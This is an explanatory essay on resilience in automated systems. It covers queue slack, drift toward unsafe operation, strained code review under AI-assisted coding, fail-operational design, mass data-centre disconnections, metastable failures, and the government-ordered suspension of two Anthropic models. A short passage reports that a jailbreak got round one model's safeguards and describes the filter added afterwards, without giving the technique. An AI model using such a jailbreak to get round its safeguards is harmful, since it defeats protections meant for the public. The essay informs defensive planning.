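With 38 reviewers, the queue reaches 1,400 cases in the first hour, only slightly more than with 45. But this team can clear only 40 extra cases an hour afterwards, so it needs 35 hours to recover, five times as long as the larger team. On an ordinary day, the two teams give nearly the same service.

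The queue also has to hold each claim until someone reviews it. Suppose the retailer has promised customers a quick answer, and the software automatically approves any claim that has waited an hour. Even with 45 reviewers, claims that arrive more than about 43 minutes into the fault would wait that long, and the software would pay them without a review.

### A hospital with no empty beds

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how a full queue in one hospital department can block another. The title is slang from nuclear power, where a boiler "goes solid" when water fills it and leaves no room for steam. The boiler then behaves very differently and becomes hard to control.

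At a large American hospital, surgeons were finishing a routine operation on patient A, who needed a place in the recovery room. The recovery room was full, partly because patient B was waiting there for an intensive care bed. Patient C occupied that bed and was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed belonged to patient D. Patient D was ready to leave, but the relative driving him home was late, and that delay held up the operating theatre. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks.

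Hospital departments are normally loosely coupled, because new patients can wait for a while in the recovery room or the emergency department when intensive care is full. When every department is full, each depends on small events in the others. Staff also start hiding the remaining slack. They might say that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for someone else. This helps their own department but keeps the hospital full.

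Cook and Rasmussen support their argument with cases and a conceptual model, not with accident rates, and they note that little research existed on the subject. They acknowledge that a full hospital can be more profitable because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

### Why slack disappears

The retailer would save $210 an hour, or $1.8 million a year, by cutting its reviewers, who are paid $30 an hour each, from 45 to 38. Customers would hardly notice, because the mean wait would rise only from two seconds to about a minute. Managers would see the saving immediately but not the longer recovery time until a fault occurred, perhaps years later. A competitor that made the same cut could charge lower prices.

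The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this process in general terms in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). In his model, an organisation has to stay away from three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push it away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from an unbearable workload by saving effort. Both pressures move it towards unsafe operation.

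Nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary is. Backup protections make it harder to see, because when one decays, the others still work and nothing visibly changes. Rasmussen therefore expected such protections to wear away wherever the pressure to cut costs was strong. He saw this pattern in the Bhopal and Chernobyl accidents, which Perrow had excluded from his theory. He thought the mistakes that set off such accidents mattered less than the ordinary cost-cutting that made those mistakes dangerous.

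Cook and Rasmussen add that organisations usually set themselves a safety margin and sometimes cross it. If nothing bad happens, the new position gradually becomes normal. They also quote Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", which holds that "every system always operates at its capacity" because people use each improvement to do more work. According to the 2021 blog post *Transgressing the boundaries*, David Woods, who studied the 18 aviation incidents with Rayo, calls the demand behind this "faster/better/cheaper pressure".

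*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the theory into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift towards the boundary. The result shows that the theory is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way. Like Perrow's theory, Rasmussen's theory rests mostly on cases that ended in accidents.

### The case against idle capacity

Lean production, which grew out of Toyota's car factories, treats spare stock and idle time as waste. Its supporters argue that slack also hides faults. If a factory keeps a week's supply of parts between two machines, the first machine can make bad parts for days before anyone tries to use one. With only an hour's supply, the fault soon stops the line and someone has to fix it.

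The same could happen in the refund system. Suppose a minor fault increases referrals by 10%, to 792 an hour. A team of 45 would absorb them with a mean wait of about ten seconds, so the fault might go unnoticed for months. With 38 reviewers, the wait would reach an hour within a day, and people would ask why. The retailer can get this warning and still keep its spare reviewers by setting an alarm on the number of referrals, which rises by 10% whatever the size of the team.

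Rasmussen was sceptical of wide safety margins for another reason. He argued that people adapt to them and that the margins then shrink unpredictably. He thought it could be safer to work close to a boundary that everyone can see. For the retailer, this might mean displaying the current recovery time next to the staffing cost, so that a manager who cuts seven reviewers sees it rise from 7 hours to 35.

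Idle staff may also cost more than the delays they prevent. If referrals triple for an hour once every 1,000 hours, the seven extra reviewers cost $210,000 per fault and save customers about 20,000 hours of waiting in total. That is roughly $10 for each hour of waiting avoided, which is hard to justify when a claim is for a $40 refund.

A reserve that does other work until it is needed is much cheaper. The retailer could keep 38 reviewers and train 30 customer service staff to help them. If those 30 joined once the fault was over, the team would clear the queue in about 2.2 hours instead of 35, for around $2,000 in wages plus the cost of training. But the same fault may keep them busy, because customers whose refunds are late will call customer service. Waymo's emergency phone line slowed down for a similar reason during the San Francisco power cut.

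### Code review as a bottleneck

Software development offers the best recent measurements of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers usually submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, using AI tools with no spending limit. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Total changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

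| Review of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

There were so many more changes that the number receiving a human comment still rose by about two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

At first, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merge. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Merge times across all changes fell again because more changes skipped this kind of review. The company had met its target partly by weakening a safeguard, much as Rasmussen would have predicted, and the number of merged changes did not reveal this.

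He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. The AI reviewers may have worked well, or some of the lost human reviews may have contributed little. The damage may also take longer to appear, since the study did not measure outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of the respondents, 56% said AI-assisted programming had made it harder to keep up with reviews, while 22% said it had made it easier. Most thought AI tools had made their own reviews faster and better, but those who used the tools reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were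 the most likely to try AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined human review of code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for AI-assisted changes was about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. But the rate fell below 30% for a highly automated group, which the paper calls "fleet operators". Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so automation does not explain the whole difference.

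*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains the bottleneck with Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, which says that speeding up one step of a process does not increase output if a later step is already at capacity. The paper cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but their review times rose by 91%. Review was slowing these teams but did not stop their output from growing. They may also have been reviewing less carefully.

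### Slowing AI-assisted coding on purpose

A company that cannot add reviewers can slow the work that reaches them. Amazon appears to have done so in March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on its retail website. In one, customers could not check out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. The measures were temporary and covered about 335 systems, according to Business Insider, as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*.

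Reports differ on what the friction involved. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki. An early version of an internal document had blamed "GenAI-assisted changes" for a series of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting about them. The evidence that Amazon added checks on critical systems is fairly good, but the rule about senior engineers remains disputed. These reports came too early to show whether the checks reduced outages.

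Roytburg points out that Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. The reports don't show that the cuts caused the incidents, but extra checks need experienced people with time to do them.

Extra approvals can create a long queue. Suppose a senior engineer reviews ten changes in an eight-hour day, at 30 minutes each. The engineer is busy 62.5% of the time, and by the simple queue formula a change takes 80 minutes on average, including the wait. If AI tools raise the number to 15 a day, the engineer is busy 94% of the time and a change takes eight working hours. Capping the number at 12 would cut this to two hours, but the team would have to give up a fifth of its changes.

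Newman and colleagues' survey gives some support to limiting what reaches reviewers. Of the developers whose teams blocked very large changes, about 60% ranked this among the two most helpful measures they had seen. The figure was about 65% for asking authors to check their own changes first, and about 35% for assigning more people or hours to review. These are opinions, and the researchers did not test whether any of the measures reduced faults.

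The cap can vary within a program. In *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, Richardson (2026), a software consultant, recommends setting a separate speed for each part. He would let AI agents work quickly on routine code that is easy to test, and slow them down on the central logic, where a team member has to understand each change before it goes in. The retailer could let an agent rewrite its help pages freely but accept only a few changes a week to the code that approves refunds.

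## When stopping or restarting does harm

Most of the measures so far make a system do less when something goes wrong. This suits the retailer, because unpaid refunds can wait in a queue. Other systems do harm as soon as they stop, when many of them stop at once, or when they all restart together.

### Systems with no safe state

A fail-safe system moves to its safe state when a part fails, without anyone having to act. In a train's air brakes, for example, air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released, so the brakes come on if the pipe breaks.

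A kill switch helps only if stopping is safe. A self-driving car travelling at 30 metres a second in the middle lane of a motorway cannot safely switch off its steering, and even a controlled stop would leave it in the path of other traffic. It needs a fail-operational design, which keeps essential functions working after a fault, at least until the car reaches a safe place. In what engineers call degraded operation, the car might slow to 15 metres a second, stop overtaking and leave at the next exit.

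A fail-operational system needs spare parts that can take over. If a car has two computers and they disagree, it can detect a fault but not tell which computer is faulty, whereas three computers can take a majority vote. A cheaper option is a simple backup that can only brake and follow a lane. If the exit is two kilometres away, the backup has to work for a little over two minutes. A backup that fails at random every 1,000 hours on average has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of failing in that time. This assumes that the original fault has not damaged the backup too, so the main system and the backup should not share a power supply or software.

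Degraded operation can also be safer than a shutdown in a clinic. Suppose a clinic receives 200 patient messages an hour, ten of them urgent, and uses software to put the urgent ones first. Nurses can read 50 an hour. A fault then makes the software miss half of the urgent messages. If the clinic switches it off, the nurses have to read everything in order of arrival, and a patient who writes two hours later joins a queue of 300 messages and waits six hours. All ten urgent messages an hour would be delayed like this, while the faulty software delays five. The clinic should keep using the software until someone repairs it, and add a simple search for phrases such as "chest pain" to find some of the messages it misses.

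The retailer's queue is safe only for a while, because each day of a complete halt would hold back about $24 million in refunds.

### When many systems stop at once

A stop that protects one system can harm others if thousands of similar systems do the same. The best measurements of this effect come from an incident in northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid, investigated the incident.

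NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an incident that began with a faulty lightning arrester on a transmission line at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. The utility's equipment disconnected the line and then automatically tried to reconnect it several times, a common practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, so each attempt caused another one. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal, and each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second.

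Data centres protect their computers and cooling equipment from such dips by switching to batteries or generators. Many switch back within moments, but some stay on backup power after three dips within a minute, until a person reconnects them. That evening the first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres.

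A sudden loss of customers is a problem for a grid because power stations then produce more than people use, which raises the frequency and voltage. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz, above the normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment. NERC judged that neither rise threatened the grid, but planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of so much demand.

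A larger incident followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected after a fault on one line. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes. The second wave of disconnections is more worrying than the first because protective stops caused it.

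PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, puts more weight on poor coordination. He argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting in 2024 was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody had coordinated the rule that counts dips with the utility's reconnection attempts. Poor coordination explains most of the 2024 loss, but it fits the first wave of 2026 less well because a single fault triggered that one.

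Data centres could stay connected during short dips, a practice engineers call ride-through. Savalia acknowledges that this would let disturbances reach further into the buildings, and that some sites would need design changes that take years. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for such customers by the end of the year. PJM expects minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

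The same problem can arise in software. Suppose 50 retailers use one fraud-scoring service, each sends it 600 requests a minute, and each has a circuit breaker that switches to the same backup service. If the main service slows briefly, all the breakers may open together and send the backup 30,000 requests a minute. A backup built for 5,000 would probably fail. The retailers could avoid this by using different backups, or by agreeing how much of the backup's capacity each may use.

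### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

A stop can also harm people who depend on a system that is still working, as when the US government's June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was for a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
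|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials tell Anthropic to withdraw them |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order, and then disables both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Most customers therefore had the models for three days and then lost them for about 19. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) relays what a source familiar with the matter told Axios about the first contact. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions only the written order.

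*The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, explains why the order depended on nationality. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately. Other companies also offered Fable in their own products, so Anthropic would probably have needed information about their users too.

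Anthropic's older models kept working, which limited the disruption. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable across its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June but continued to offer other Claude models. The change went less smoothly at GitLab, another company that makes tools for programmers. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from the next day, reports that users who selected Fable received an error and that the failed requests caused high error rates in GitLab's own services. Users could manually choose another model, and engineers eventually removed Fable from the services.

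Customers could expect little compensation for a suspended service. A legal commentary published by Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which allow the company to suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude its liability for the resulting losses. The commentary advises businesses to plan and test a fallback, such as another provider, older technology or manual work.

Accounts of the government's reasons differ. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were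 necessary. Anthropic also said the letter lacked specific details, but understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the partner that had reported the jailbreak to the government.

On 12 June, Anthropic described the findings as a small number of minor, previously known software vulnerabilities. It later added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but said every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The published accounts do not include the Amazon report, so outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the risk was.

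The two sides also described the approval of Fable differently. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved the model before its release. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said his department had worked with the company over the previous two weeks to "analyze and approve" it. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks.

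Anthropic's eventual fix was a form of degraded operation. Anthropic says a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Each blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests than before, but those users still get an answer.

The retailer could prepare for such a suspension by keeping its previous refund model ready. Suppose the old model wrongly approves 2% of claims, compared with 1% for the current model. Using it for 19 days would cost an extra $6.6 million in wrong payments, while a complete halt would hold back about $460 million in refunds. The retailer could check that the old model still works by running it on copies of a few claims each day without acting on its decisions.

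### Overload that outlasts its cause

Restarting a system can be as risky as stopping it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "metastable failure" for cases where a system stays overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary overload, from which a system recovers once the extra load disappears.

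Suppose the refund system's fraud-scoring service can answer 1,000 requests a minute, in order of arrival. The refund software normally sends 600 a minute. If it gets no answer within ten seconds, it tries again, up to four attempts in all.

1. The service stops for one minute. Retries add to the new requests, and by the end of the minute 1,800 are waiting.
2. The service starts again at full speed, but needs 108 seconds to clear that backlog.
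3. Each answer therefore arrives after the refund software has given up on the request. The software ignores the answer and has already tried again.
4. With four attempts for every claim, the service receives 2,400 requests a minute and answers 1,000. The backlog grows by 1,400 a minute.

The service is now fully occupied with answers that nobody uses, and waiting will not help, even though it easily handled the same number of customers before. A pause of less than ten seconds would have done no lasting harm, because the service would have answered every request in time.

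Tanglao (2022), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, quotes the 2021 paper's finding that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable, in this case the retry. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports from organisations of many sizes and studied 22 metastable failures in depth. They found the problem outside Facebook, where the earlier examples came from, but their search cannot show how common it is because companies publish reports on only some of their outages.

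### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's cloud outage of June 2025 shows how a restart can prolong a failure. On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, a program that checks requests to its services against customers' quotas and other policies. Google's report says the company released the feature region by region (quoted in Willison, 2025), but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it required a particular kind of policy change. CrowdStrike's February release had passed its staged rollout for much the same reason.

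That policy change came at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June. It spread to every region within seconds, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, and Service Control crashed. Cyber Security News reports that Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and within 40 minutes deployed a "red-button" switch to disable the faulty part. Most regions recovered within two hours.

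Recovery took longer in us-central1, one of Google's larger regions. As copies of Service Control restarted there, their requests overloaded the database they shared. According to a copy of Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a Google customer, Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, which would have spread out the requests. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. Full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. If that time and the 40 minutes both run from the start of the outage, about three quarters of the recovery time came after Google had a switch for the original fault.

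BTW Media reports that Google's public status page depended on the failed systems, which delayed the first notice to customers by about an hour.

### Restarting gradually

An operator has to keep the load on a restarting system below its capacity until the backlog is gone. Suppose the retailer's engineers step in ten minutes after the fraud-scoring service comes back. By then about 16,000 requests are waiting at the service, and 6,600 claims have no decision. The engineers could restart the system as follows:

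1. Discard the 16,000 old requests, since the refund software no longer wants the answers. Deliberately dropping work in this way is called load shedding.
2. Let new claims through. They need 600 requests a minute, which leaves 400 to spare.
3. Return the 6,600 held claims at 300 a minute, with a random delay for each. This takes 22 minutes. Returning them all at once would create a backlog of more than six minutes and start the failure again.

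If the service discarded any request that had waited more than five seconds, its answers would arrive in time to be useful, and it would recover by itself. With the retry budget described earlier, waits would fall below ten seconds about a minute and a half after the restart.

Software circuit breakers manage the return to normal with a half-open state, and stock exchanges do so with a reopening auction. Electricity grids need an equivalent. NERC recommends that agreements with large customers limit how fast they reconnect, because 1,000 megawatts of demand returning at once could disturb the grid as much as losing it did.

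Engineers can also look for the danger before an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and service emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. The retailer could at least stop its test copy for a minute under normal load, restart it and check that it recovers without help.

### Do safety devices make systems less safe?

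The counting rule in Virginia and the retries in the refund system are protective features that made matters worse. They fit Perrow's warning about extra safety devices. One of his examples was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where the designers added a piece of metal late in the project as a safety feature. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's ideas to nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. In a 2004 article he described three ways adding backups can backfire. A single cause may disable several backups, or a backup may itself create a new fault. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. They may also take more risks because of the extra protection. Perrow had noticed the last effect at sea, where radar encouraged captains to sail faster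 in poor visibility.

The retailer could make the same mistake. Suppose a new circuit breaker prevents 80% of the loss from each fault, and managers then feel safe enough to skip staged rollouts. If faults become five times as frequent, total losses will be the same as before the breaker was installed.

This objection is weaker against a device that is simple, independent and tested. Ten parts that can all affect one another form 45 pairs. An eleventh part adds ten more pairs if it connects to all the others, but only one if it connects to a single part. A $200 cap on each refund, enforced by the payment company, is close to the second case because it compares the refund amount with a fixed limit and needs no information from the refund model. The cap can still block a valid refund, but that failure is easy to understand and repair.

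A second stopping device helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose the retailer has two devices for stopping payments, and each fails one time in 50. If the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 2,500. If half of each device's failures come from a shared cause, such as a network fault, both fail about one time in 100.

Many organisations have not met the third condition. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. An untested switch may well fail when someone needs it. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from such a finding.

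A reliable safety device may encourage more risk-taking than an unreliable one, so good design does not solve this problem. The retailer can watch for it by recording how often its breaker trips for a real fault. If that number rises after the breaker is installed, staff may be relying on it to catch mistakes they used to prevent.
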